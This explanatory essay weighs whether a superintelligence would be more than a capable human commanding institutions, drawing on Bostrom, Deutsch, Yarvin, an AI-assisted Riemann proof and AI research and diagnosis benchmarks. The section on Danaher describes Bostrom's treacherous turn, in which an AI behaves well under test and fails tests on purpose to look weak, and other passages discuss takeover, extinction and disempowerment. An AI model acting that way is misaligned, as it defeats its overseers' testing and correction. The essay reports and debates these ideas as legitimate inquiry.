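# Would a superintelligence be more than a very capable human with command of institutions?

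## What does it mean to say a superintelligence would be only a villain with servants?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive domains, from mathematics to persuasion. Some researchers believe such a system could take control of the world from people, or kill everyone. Others think this greatly overstates what intelligence can do. They expect a superintelligence to be at most a very capable agent with a lot of resources, and many such agents have existed before.

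These critics compare a superintelligence to the villain of a James Bond film. He has money, scientists on his payroll, a hidden base and a few hundred henchmen, and he is often cleverer than the people hunting him. But he has no powers that people lack. Engineers built his rocket, he bribed his friends in government, and if his henchmen all left, he would be just a rich man on his own. A machine in his position may think faster than he does, forget nothing and run as thousands of copies. The critics say it would have no other advantage that matters, because it would still have to pay, persuade, trick or threaten people into doing things for it. Their opponents answer that a mind far enough above the human range could do things that no villain, company or state could do, and that it would find henchmen useful but wouldn't need them.

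### How Good and Bostrom define the term

I. J. Good, a mathematician then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known early statement in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is mostly about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning, but people remember the definition near the start. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

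Good's standard requires the machine to beat the cleverest individual at every kind of thinking, but not to beat a government department or a pharmaceutical company. Good also left open how the machines would think. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network, but declined to guess what principles its successors would come up with.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its present name and most of its vocabulary. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. The film villain uses social skills to recruit people, win their trust and keep them in line, and by this definition a superintelligence would be better at these things than any person.

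Most writers now quote the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom calls it tentative. A chess program does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The definition does not depend on how the system works or whether it has any conscious experience. In the next chapter, Bostrom makes the comparison stricter by measuring the system against "the best current human minds" instead of just humans, but he is still comparing it with individuals.

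Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses "superhuman" for systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower standard than Good's or Bostrom's. Google DeepMind sets a higher standard than Grace, with a definition that compares the system with large organisations. A system could meet Grace's definition and fall far short of DeepMind's, so anyone making a claim about what "a superintelligence" could do needs to specify which people or organisations it is meant to outperform.

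The word also has a recent political use in the United States. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most of their documents. For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, so the new one covers every AI system, however modest. In TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé objects that the phrase already has a specific meaning in the technology world, and he defines it as Bostrom does. An official American statement about "super intelligence" may therefore have no bearing on the machines that Good and Bostrom describe.

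### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover quite different machines, and he divides them into three forms.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, by which Bostrom means several orders of magnitude. His example is a computer model of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do roughly nine hundred years of thinking in an eight-hour day.

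A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion has the calibre of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. Bostrom counts firms, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole as existing cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence has to far outperform organisations as well as individuals.

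A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Intensive training does not bring a chimpanzee to human levels of language or planning, and people might stand in the same relation to such a machine. He admits that the notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the human range. He still thinks it likely that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that no number of ordinary people working together ever could, because the problems have too many interlocking parts for anyone to split them into steps and check each step separately.

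The practical difference between speed and numbers is easy to underrate. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also spend time talking to each other. In the discussion under the notes, one reader also doubted the MegaEarth arithmetic, arguing that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts. Another participant replied, about science, that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Neither had evidence that could settle the question, but the exchange matters for anyone who pictures a superintelligence as many copies of a clever person, because the value of extra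 copies depends on the task.

Bostrom groups the three forms under one word because each of them, given time, could develop the technology to create the other two. He calls this their indirect reach and says that it is equal, though their direct reach, meaning what each can do as it stands, differs. People who grant that machines could have superhuman speed and numbers but doubt that superhuman quality exists therefore disagree with Bostrom about what such a machine could eventually become, as well as about what it would be at the start.

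### Three theses

All of these definitions concern capability, which is what a system can do at a task, rather than power, which is the ability to change the world as one wishes. A person can easily have one without the other. A chess champion has a rare capability but hardly any power, and a dull heir to a throne may have a great deal of power. Much of the disagreement about film villains is over how far capability turns into power.

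Critics hold the *deflationary view* that a superintelligence would be only an agent with human-level methods and privileged command of people and institutions. Human-level methods are the means people already have: money, persuasion, fraud, hacking, politics, known weapons and ordinary research. An AI's servants are the people it commands, whether or not they know whom they serve. A contractor who accepts a job from it by email and never meets the client would be one. An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules that coordinates many people, such as a company, a state, a market or science.

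The view has three parts, and its critics and defenders often slide from one to another without noticing.

The *kind thesis* is that no way of thinking lies beyond the human one. On this view, a machine can surpass humans only in speed, memory and number of copies. In Bostrom's terms, speed and collective superintelligence are possible, but quality superintelligence is either impossible or really one of the other two.

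The *power thesis* is that what a superintelligence could achieve depends on the people, tools and institutions it commands, not on its intelligence. A film villain who gained a hundred IQ points but lost his staff would be less dangerous.

The *risk thesis* is the conclusion that a superintelligence could do nothing worse than a very powerful person or group could. Most people who bring up the film villain want to establish this thesis. If it is true, the world can treat AI as one more powerful actor and use existing methods to police it and balance its power.

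Supporters of the *strong view* deny all three. They hold that a superintelligence could do what no person or human organisation could, and that command of institutions would be only one of its routes to power. They usually begin from the history of the human species. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, credits humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. He calls brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation has developed. In the preface to the 2014 book, he adds the now well-known comparison that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on a machine in the same way.

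The risk thesis does not follow from the kind thesis and the power thesis. Suppose someone accepts both: the machine thinks as people think, only faster and in more copies, and it gets nothing done except through the people, tools and institutions under its command. That person can still believe that the worst case is worse than anything a human group could bring about. A machine in command of the same ministries and police as a human ruler could keep its hold for centuries, because it would not age and die and leave quarrelling heirs. A human group that wanted to kill every human being would have to recruit people willing to die too, whereas a machine that had secured its own power supply would survive. Neither scenario requires a new way of thinking or an unknown weapon. A defender of the risk thesis can reply, for instance, that parties and churches outlive their founders, or that a machine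 could not keep its power stations running without people. These are factual objections, and they do not show that it is contradictory to accept the first two theses and reject the third.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on AI risk, comes close to this combination. It includes short fictional scenarios in which the AIs lack some advanced capabilities but are still dangerous. It also argues that the odds in a confrontation between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making the world more resilient might be easier than alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. This argument makes most sense to someone who thinks an AI's power would come from what it could get hold of.

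Other combinations of these theses are also coherent, so evidence against one does not automatically count against the others. One can reject the kind thesis and keep the power thesis. For example, a machine might have thoughts no human could follow but be unable to act on them because its computer is disconnected. One can also keep the kind thesis and reject the power thesis. A population of ordinary minds at MegaEarth scale might invent decisive new technology by finishing the research before everyone else, and its power would then come from its thinking.

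### Mass deaths, disempowerment, extinction

The risk thesis is about the worst outcome, and people use the word "catastrophe" for at least three different ones.

Bill Gates warned of *mass deaths* when he said, according to TechCentral.ie, that AI could become powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", or about one in eight people now alive. The survivors would inherit a ruined world, but they would still run it and could rebuild over generations.

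*Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer their collective future, whether or not anyone dies. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. A handover could be peaceful, and many people might not notice when it became irreversible. Bostrom's gorillas are in roughly this condition. They are alive, but humans decide what happens to them.

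*Extinction* is the death of everyone. Bostrom counts it among the possible results of superintelligence. He and, later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote takeover stories that tried to show how a machine might cause it.

These outcomes can be ranked by how much chance of recovery they leave, but they are harder to rank by harm. Extinction includes both mass deaths and disempowerment. Either of those can happen without the other, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a billion deaths would be worse than a bloodless and permanent loss of self-government.

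The scale also shows that the risk thesis is ambiguous. "No worse than what a very powerful group could do" sounds reassuring if the comparison is with what such groups have done so far. Human-made wars and famines have killed tens of millions of people at a time, but no group has ruled the whole world or come near to ending the species. With the weapons and institutions that now exist, a group may be able to do much worse. If a human group could already cause extinction, the risk thesis is true but not reassuring, because no outcome on the scale is worse.

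## Would it think in ways people cannot, or only faster and with more memory?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made probably the fullest argument that a superintelligence would surpass people only in speed and memory. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. If he is right, a superintelligence could reach an explanation sooner than people and remember more of the details, but it could never have an explanation that people were unable to grasp.

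He starts from the fact that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. Alan Turing showed this for an idealised machine in 1936, and Deutsch argued in 1985 that such a computer could also simulate any physical object. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could imitate anything a brain does. The reverse also holds, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can work through any program by hand.

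Deutsch also thinks that people learn about the world by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that a creature either has this ability or lacks it. He compares it to ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number, so no later system can write a whole number that this one can't. Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations, and that there is no further jump to make.

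The remaining differences are speed and memory, and tools can make up for a lack of either. An astronomer who cannot do the arithmetic, for example, uses a computer. Deutsch rejects the idea that some mind could grasp things people never could, whatever tools they had. He says this amounts to calling part of the world inexplicable, which he thinks is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

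The part about computers is well established, but it proves less than it seems to. A clerk who followed a translation program by hand might, after a very long time, produce a good English version of a Chinese poem without understanding any Chinese. Since someone can carry out every step without having the thought, the argument depends on the claim about explanation, which Deutsch supports with an analogy rather than a proof. The ability to explain might be all or nothing, as he says, or it might come in degrees, like strength.

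### Counting the ways to think

Other defenders of the kind thesis try to list everything a mind can do. One account defines intelligence as the ability to make sense of incomplete information and conflicting demands when resources are limited. A mind can respond to constraints on resources, information or structure by reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring or reorganising. Working through the possibilities is supposed to give exactly eight modes of thinking. On this account, a machine could get better at all eight, and could even redesign itself to do so, but it would be approaching a ceiling because it could not add another mode.

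Even if the list is complete, its modes are broad enough to allow enormous differences within each. Every good chess move attacks, defends or prepares for later, whether a club player or a champion makes it. A chimpanzee working out how to reach fruit also reallocates and reinterprets, so if sharing modes put people and machines on one level, it would put chimpanzees there too. Defenders of the list challenge their critics to describe a ninth mode. The critics' failure to do so is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a mind that lacked a mode would presumably be unable to describe it.

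Under the same account, a result that people could not follow even in principle, with unlimited time and teaching, is noise and not the work of a higher intelligence. Likewise, a mathematician whose proof nobody can follow has failed to communicate a proof. This test makes the kind thesis true by definition, because anything that might count against it is classed as noise. It also ignores other ways to show a result's worth. For example, a tranquilliser dart works on a chimpanzee that could never follow its design.

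### The gap between people and chimpanzees

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence rests largely on the comparison with chimpanzees. A common objection is that "smarter" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is many abilities rather than one. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, concluded from this that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. That would not make chimpanzees any safer, since in Russell's view they survive only because people allow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*,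 an online supplement to their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that it runs into limits and bottlenecks, but add that human intelligence put people on the moon despite its own many limits.

This answers Kelly's objection but not Deutsch's. Deutsch agrees that people differ from chimpanzees in kind, because people can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, but he denies that there is another such gap above us. We cannot tell from this one gap whether there are others.

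Biology provides some support for the strong view. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of much the same kinds of cell. If something close to "more of the same" was enough to produce language and science, then the claim that a machine would only have more of what people have is not very reassuring. Deutsch can reply that the extra brain mattered because it took our ancestors past the threshold, and that adding more beyond that point would not produce another such change. Both explanations fit the evidence, and there is no third species to test them against.

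### What unlimited time leaves out

Defenders of the view that a superintelligence would not differ in kind from people rely on the words "in principle". In principle, a home computer from 1982 could run a modern language model if someone attached enough memory, but it would take months or years to produce each word. Deutsch's argument treats that computer as equal to a modern one because both can run the same programs, yet it would be far too slow to replace a modern one in practice.

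*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that comparing people with a superintelligence means little without a time limit. With no limit, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The report therefore requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that works perhaps ten times faster than they do. Such a system could satisfy the kind thesis completely. People might be able to follow its every thought and still be years behind it on any problem that mattered.

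If we assume unlimited time, we also overlook differences in how well minds guess. Two detectives may have the same clues, memory and week to work, yet only one works out who did it. Deutsch could reply that the other would get there eventually by making and criticising more guesses. But "speed" is a poor description of the advantage of needing fewer clues, especially when no more are available. The top of Genewein and colleagues' scale of intelligence is a theoretical agent that learns as much as possible from whatever evidence it gets. No computer could run it, but improved machines could come closer to it, and nothing suggests that human brains are already close.

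Still, the "in principle" version of the thesis has some practical value. If people can eventually follow anything a machine comes up with, then given enough time they can investigate what it did, learn from it and catch its mistakes. They can also measure how long this takes.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood set. This amounts to saying that prime numbers are distributed as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

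The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and there was no article to read. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante counted 175,187 files. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than sixteen years to get through the proof at ten seconds a line, or about a century at a minute a line.

Computers checked the proof within a day. Lean's central part, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust one program's check of another's work. The kernel applies fixed rules, whereas a model like Claude works statistically, and programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in the rest. According to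 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. To make sure that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis and not just something similar, the Lean community compared it with the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already reviewed. On November 21 they certified both the statement and the proof.

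The check established that the hypothesis is true, but not which of the 17.4 million lines contain the important idea, why the idea works or what else it might prove. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. People who work on a problem for years pick it up from their failures, but a machine's proof can be correct without it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was thrilled by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it.

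Mathematicians had trusted a computer's check before. In 2020, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, asked Lean's users and others who do similar work to verify one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough to judge it. After six months they confirmed that he was right. But Scholze wrote that proof and could explain it, whereas Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warns that his account of those parts "might make zero sense".

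His account does at least show what sort of idea Claude had. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier part of mathematics, and Alpöge wanted to imitate his argument. Stepanov's method relies on calculus, which does not work on whole numbers, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He thought a chain of transformations called theta lifts might work, with each link contributing a little. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's comment that this line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, to which Alpöge added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

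People also say that good human ideas are surprising beforehand and seem inevitable afterwards. The rest of the material is also familiar. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said the proof seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past fifty years, and people developed nearly all of that.

### How quickly people caught up

On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof. At a minute a line and eight hours a day, a person could read it in a little over five months, so in five days the reading time had fallen from a century by more than 99%. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the shorter proof, also describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. One of its central ideas is that the proof builds highly divisible mathematical objects.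 Their divisibility tends to make them large, while other constraints limit their size, and together these opposing effects give the estimate that the proof needs.

On December 2, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), from the Italian site MeteoWeb, explains that Holtz constructs a weighted sum over prime numbers and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...). She proves that if the sum's average stays below a certain limit, the hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the line would make the sum swing upward past the limit. She does not prove that the average stays below the limit, which is the hardest part of the argument, so her readers must still rely on the Lean proof for that step.

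Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians could follow the outline and part of the detail. The longer write-ups are of limited help. Two of them run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, AI did much of the work on both, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. But there is reason to expect further progress. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the company's papers on it horribly written, and within weeks he said he had condensed the argument to half a page. In that case, the difficulty came mostly from bad writing rather than an alien way of thinking. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine, however, gave up after two hours on a paper that Claude had written about a related problem. He thought there was something in it, but found it too complicated and not human.

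On the whole, this episode favours the kind thesis in its "in principle" form. The argument was very long and badly organised, but people found no insurmountable barrier to understanding it. It consisted largely of familiar material, with at least one brilliant new step that can be stated in a sentence. This is some evidence against the expectation that a superhuman proof would be permanently incomprehensible.

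They should not lower it very far, because every valid proof breaks down into steps small enough for a patient reader to check, which makes a proof a poor place to look for thoughts that people cannot follow. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would show its advantage on problems that do not break down this way, such as how to run an economy or win the trust of a hostile government. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not reach far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case the proof is little evidence about such problems either way.

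Following an idea is also easier than having it, and mathematicians had been looking for this one since 1859. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, attempts a proof without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready, but if it holds up, it will show that people could find a proof without a machine.

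People have depended on machines even to catch up. Sernau worked with Claude, Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT, and a team in Zagreb, which srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* credits with the first readable article on the proof, used another AI system. These systems supply much of the explanation, whereas the astronomer's computer, which Deutsch would call the same kind of tool, only does the arithmetic. People may be able to understand anything, as Deutsch says, and still need a machine to teach it to them in time, which would work badly if the machine were hiding something.

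### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages computers have over brains, all of which grow with computing power. The table sorts them by whether people have something similar.

| Advantage | Closest human equivalent | Degree or kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in and putting out information faster, such as several books in seconds | Reading and speaking | Degree |
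| Faster thinking, or more of it in parallel | Taking longer, or dividing the work | Degree |
| Larger working memory, and much of the internet learnt by heart | Notes and libraries | Degree, unless some ideas need many parts in mind at once |
| Moving from one computer to another | None | Kind, but of body rather than thought |
| Exact copying, memories included | Teaching an apprentice | Kind, but of life history rather than thought |
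| Sharing experience directly between copies | Conversation and writing | Kind, where copies merge what they have learnt |

The abilities least like anything in human life are copying and sharing. When an expert surgeon dies, nearly all of her skill dies with her, and her replacement needs years of training. An AI with the same skill could be copied to a thousand hospitals by the next day, and its owner could pause any copy, store it and restart it later. If the copies are similar enough, they can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that experience makes to each of them. Surgeons cannot combine their experience this way. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that a record of somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make good ones.

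These are differences in kind between the lives of people and machines, but they do not refute the kind thesis, which allows for machines that have more speed, memory and copies. A thousand surgeons who share their memories can do far more than one, but each could still explain to a human colleague what she was doing and why.

A difference in degree could produce a different way of thinking, which the kind thesis rules out. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence about how slowly people communicate. People think much faster than they can speak, so they have to compress what they know into simple general ideas and build rich internal models of the world and of each other. A machine that can send and receive huge amounts of raw data has less need to compress, so it might never form such ideas, or might form quite different ones. Lawrence counts this need to compress as an advantage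 for people, because a mind without deep general ideas may be worse at planning. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human ideas, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough to solve the problem.

### Evidence about minds that nobody can follow

If the strong view is right and a machine could have thoughts that people cannot follow, it is hard to say what would count as evidence about the machine. The legal scholar John Danaher makes this point in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* through a comparison with the philosophy of religion. Suppose a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. No good seems to come of it, so some philosophers infer that probably none does, and that a good and all-powerful God therefore probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reject the inference, saying that God may have reasons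 beyond human understanding, so how things seem to us is no guide to how they are.

Danaher thinks Bostrom argues the same way about AI. Bostrom says that testing a system in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, would not show that it is safe. An intelligent enough system with bad goals would also behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. The system might also fail tests on purpose to look weak, so neither good behaviour nor poor performance would rule out that it is dangerous.

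Danaher argues that accepting this reply would mean people could never trust any AI. Google's self-driving car might already be hiding its aims until it can act on them. He compares this to David Hume's observation that past sunrises do not prove there will be another, a correct point that everyone sensibly ignores. If the idea of a treacherous turn leads to such conclusions, perhaps its supporters should drop it or tone it down.

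But Danaher also gives the opposite argument. People judge what is far-fetched by minds like their own, which may be a bad guide to a very different mind. If so, they should worry even more than Bostrom does, and should arguably stop AI research. Believers think God made the world, so they can treat everything in it as some evidence of his character, but people can judge an AI only by its behaviour in artificial tests. Danaher does not choose between the two arguments.

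A supporter of the strong view can avoid much of this by relying less on incomprehensible minds. A treacherous turn requires only that a system has bad goals and understands that people are testing it, and researchers can look for evidence of both. Children behave better while the teacher is in the room, and how they do it is no mystery. One can also predict a result without knowing how it will come about. Russell says that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligence than they can beat AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, just by putting their stones on the right squares. A beginner can be sure of losing to AlphaGo without foreseeing a single move.

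Danaher's objection is stronger against people who argue that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. If nobody can know how such a machine would reason, then nobody can know that it would want to seize power. The Riemann proof suggests that judging reasoning people cannot follow requires an exact standard to check it against. Mathematicians could trust the proof without understanding it because they had already agreed on an exact statement of what it had to prove, and a computer could check the proof against that statement. Nobody has yet written a comparable statement of what it means for a powerful AI to be safe.

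## How far above the best people can performance go?

A machine that thought the way people do could still think far better than they do, unless the best people are already about as good as any mind can be. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, the programmer and political blogger Curtis Yarvin argues that AI poses no risk because each gain in intelligence brings less than the one before and the smartest people alive are already close to the most that intelligence can achieve. He thinks an unlimited intelligence would be much more useful than those people but would have nothing like magical powers.

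One of Yarvin's two examples is what he calls the problem of input. An AI that works through people can tell them only what they can understand, and they will act only on what seems normal to them. Yarvin imagines an AI planting a line of text in a log file to recruit a system administrator, the person who looks after an organisation's computers. The administrator would ignore it, however brilliant the AI, because what he is willing to do depends on his own mind and not on the AI's.

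The other example, the problem of ignorance, comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. Nobody has ever seen the Emperor of China's nose, and someone asks an AI how long it is. The AI might study the DNA and portraits of the emperor's relatives and guess better than any person could, but the emperor's doctor would always do better by measuring the nose. Yarvin says intelligence is only a way of finding patterns. He expects few to be left for a mind smarter than a very smart human, because so many people have already looked.

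Both examples describe real limits, but neither shows that the limit is at the human level. The administrator would probably obey an email from his boss, so some messages work on him, and one mind can be better than another at finding them. As for patterns, one of Yarvin's readers replied that humanity went thousands of years without inventing the logarithm. Inventing it required no new instrument or rare observation, yet the cleverest people alive missed it.

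Chess and Go were early tests of how close the best people had come to the best possible play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Later programs became so much stronger that no human has a realistic chance against them.

### Choosing experiments

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so research is a harder test. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data for a language model, and recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, after spending 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

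The experts and the AI systems worked under the same conditions, each with 40 hours on one powerful chip. Each decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so programming skill did not count. Jaffe and Sherburn asked how much chip time a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it would typically need about ten hours of chip time to reach a score that took an expert 23. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, whose cost was mostly salary.

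This compares models with individuals, who are not necessarily the best in the world. There were twenty-four experts for eight problems, or three per problem, so the "best human attempt" is roughly the best of three. The trend may be more informative. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means they reach good answers much sooner. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, but that improvement does not seem to have slowed at the human level.

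Jaffe and Sherburn could estimate the ceiling on performance in one part of the study, where models predicted the result of an experiment before anyone ran it. Nobody can do this perfectly, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. By repeating 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 on their scale. Guessing that the next result will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61. Current models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030.

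The experts still did some things better. The strongest began by checking how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and in the experts' submissions, and found no component in either group that was missing from the existing literature.

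Models look weaker at choosing problems, which TasteVal does not test because it gives everyone the problem to solve. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with each other. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and shows that models find the right broad directions but fall well short on specific approaches.

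These last two tests could not reveal superhuman judgement, because they count agreement with people as success. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Only later events could show who was right, and in research that can take decades.

### Diagnosing patients

In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study of medical diagnosis titled *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss what the illness might be. Like a doctor, it starts with only the patient's first complaint and has to decide what to find out next.

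According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, Microsoft's system was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while general physicians who could look things up were right in 36.1%. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system also chose tests that would have cost between a third and half as much.

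A perfect score on the difficult cases would be only 17 points higher than the system's, so any future gain must be smaller than the one Microsoft reported. Yarvin is right to expect diminishing returns here, but they begin well above the scores of the doctors in the study.

Those doctors were not the best available, however. They worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. A cardiologist would presumably do better than a general physician on an unusual heart condition. The study therefore shows a large gap between AI and a typical doctor, but it does not show how AI compares with a good hospital, or how the system would do with a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom.

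OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 78.9% of the difficult cases right when given only a short instruction, so most of the gap did not come from Microsoft's own design.

### Codes that experts had checked

The strongest evidence against Yarvin's claim that few patterns remain comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Cryptographers publish their designs so that others can try to break them, and they trust a design only after many people have failed.

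HAWK is a method of signing digital messages so that the recipient can be sure who sent them. Its designers included Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). They designed it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition to become an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

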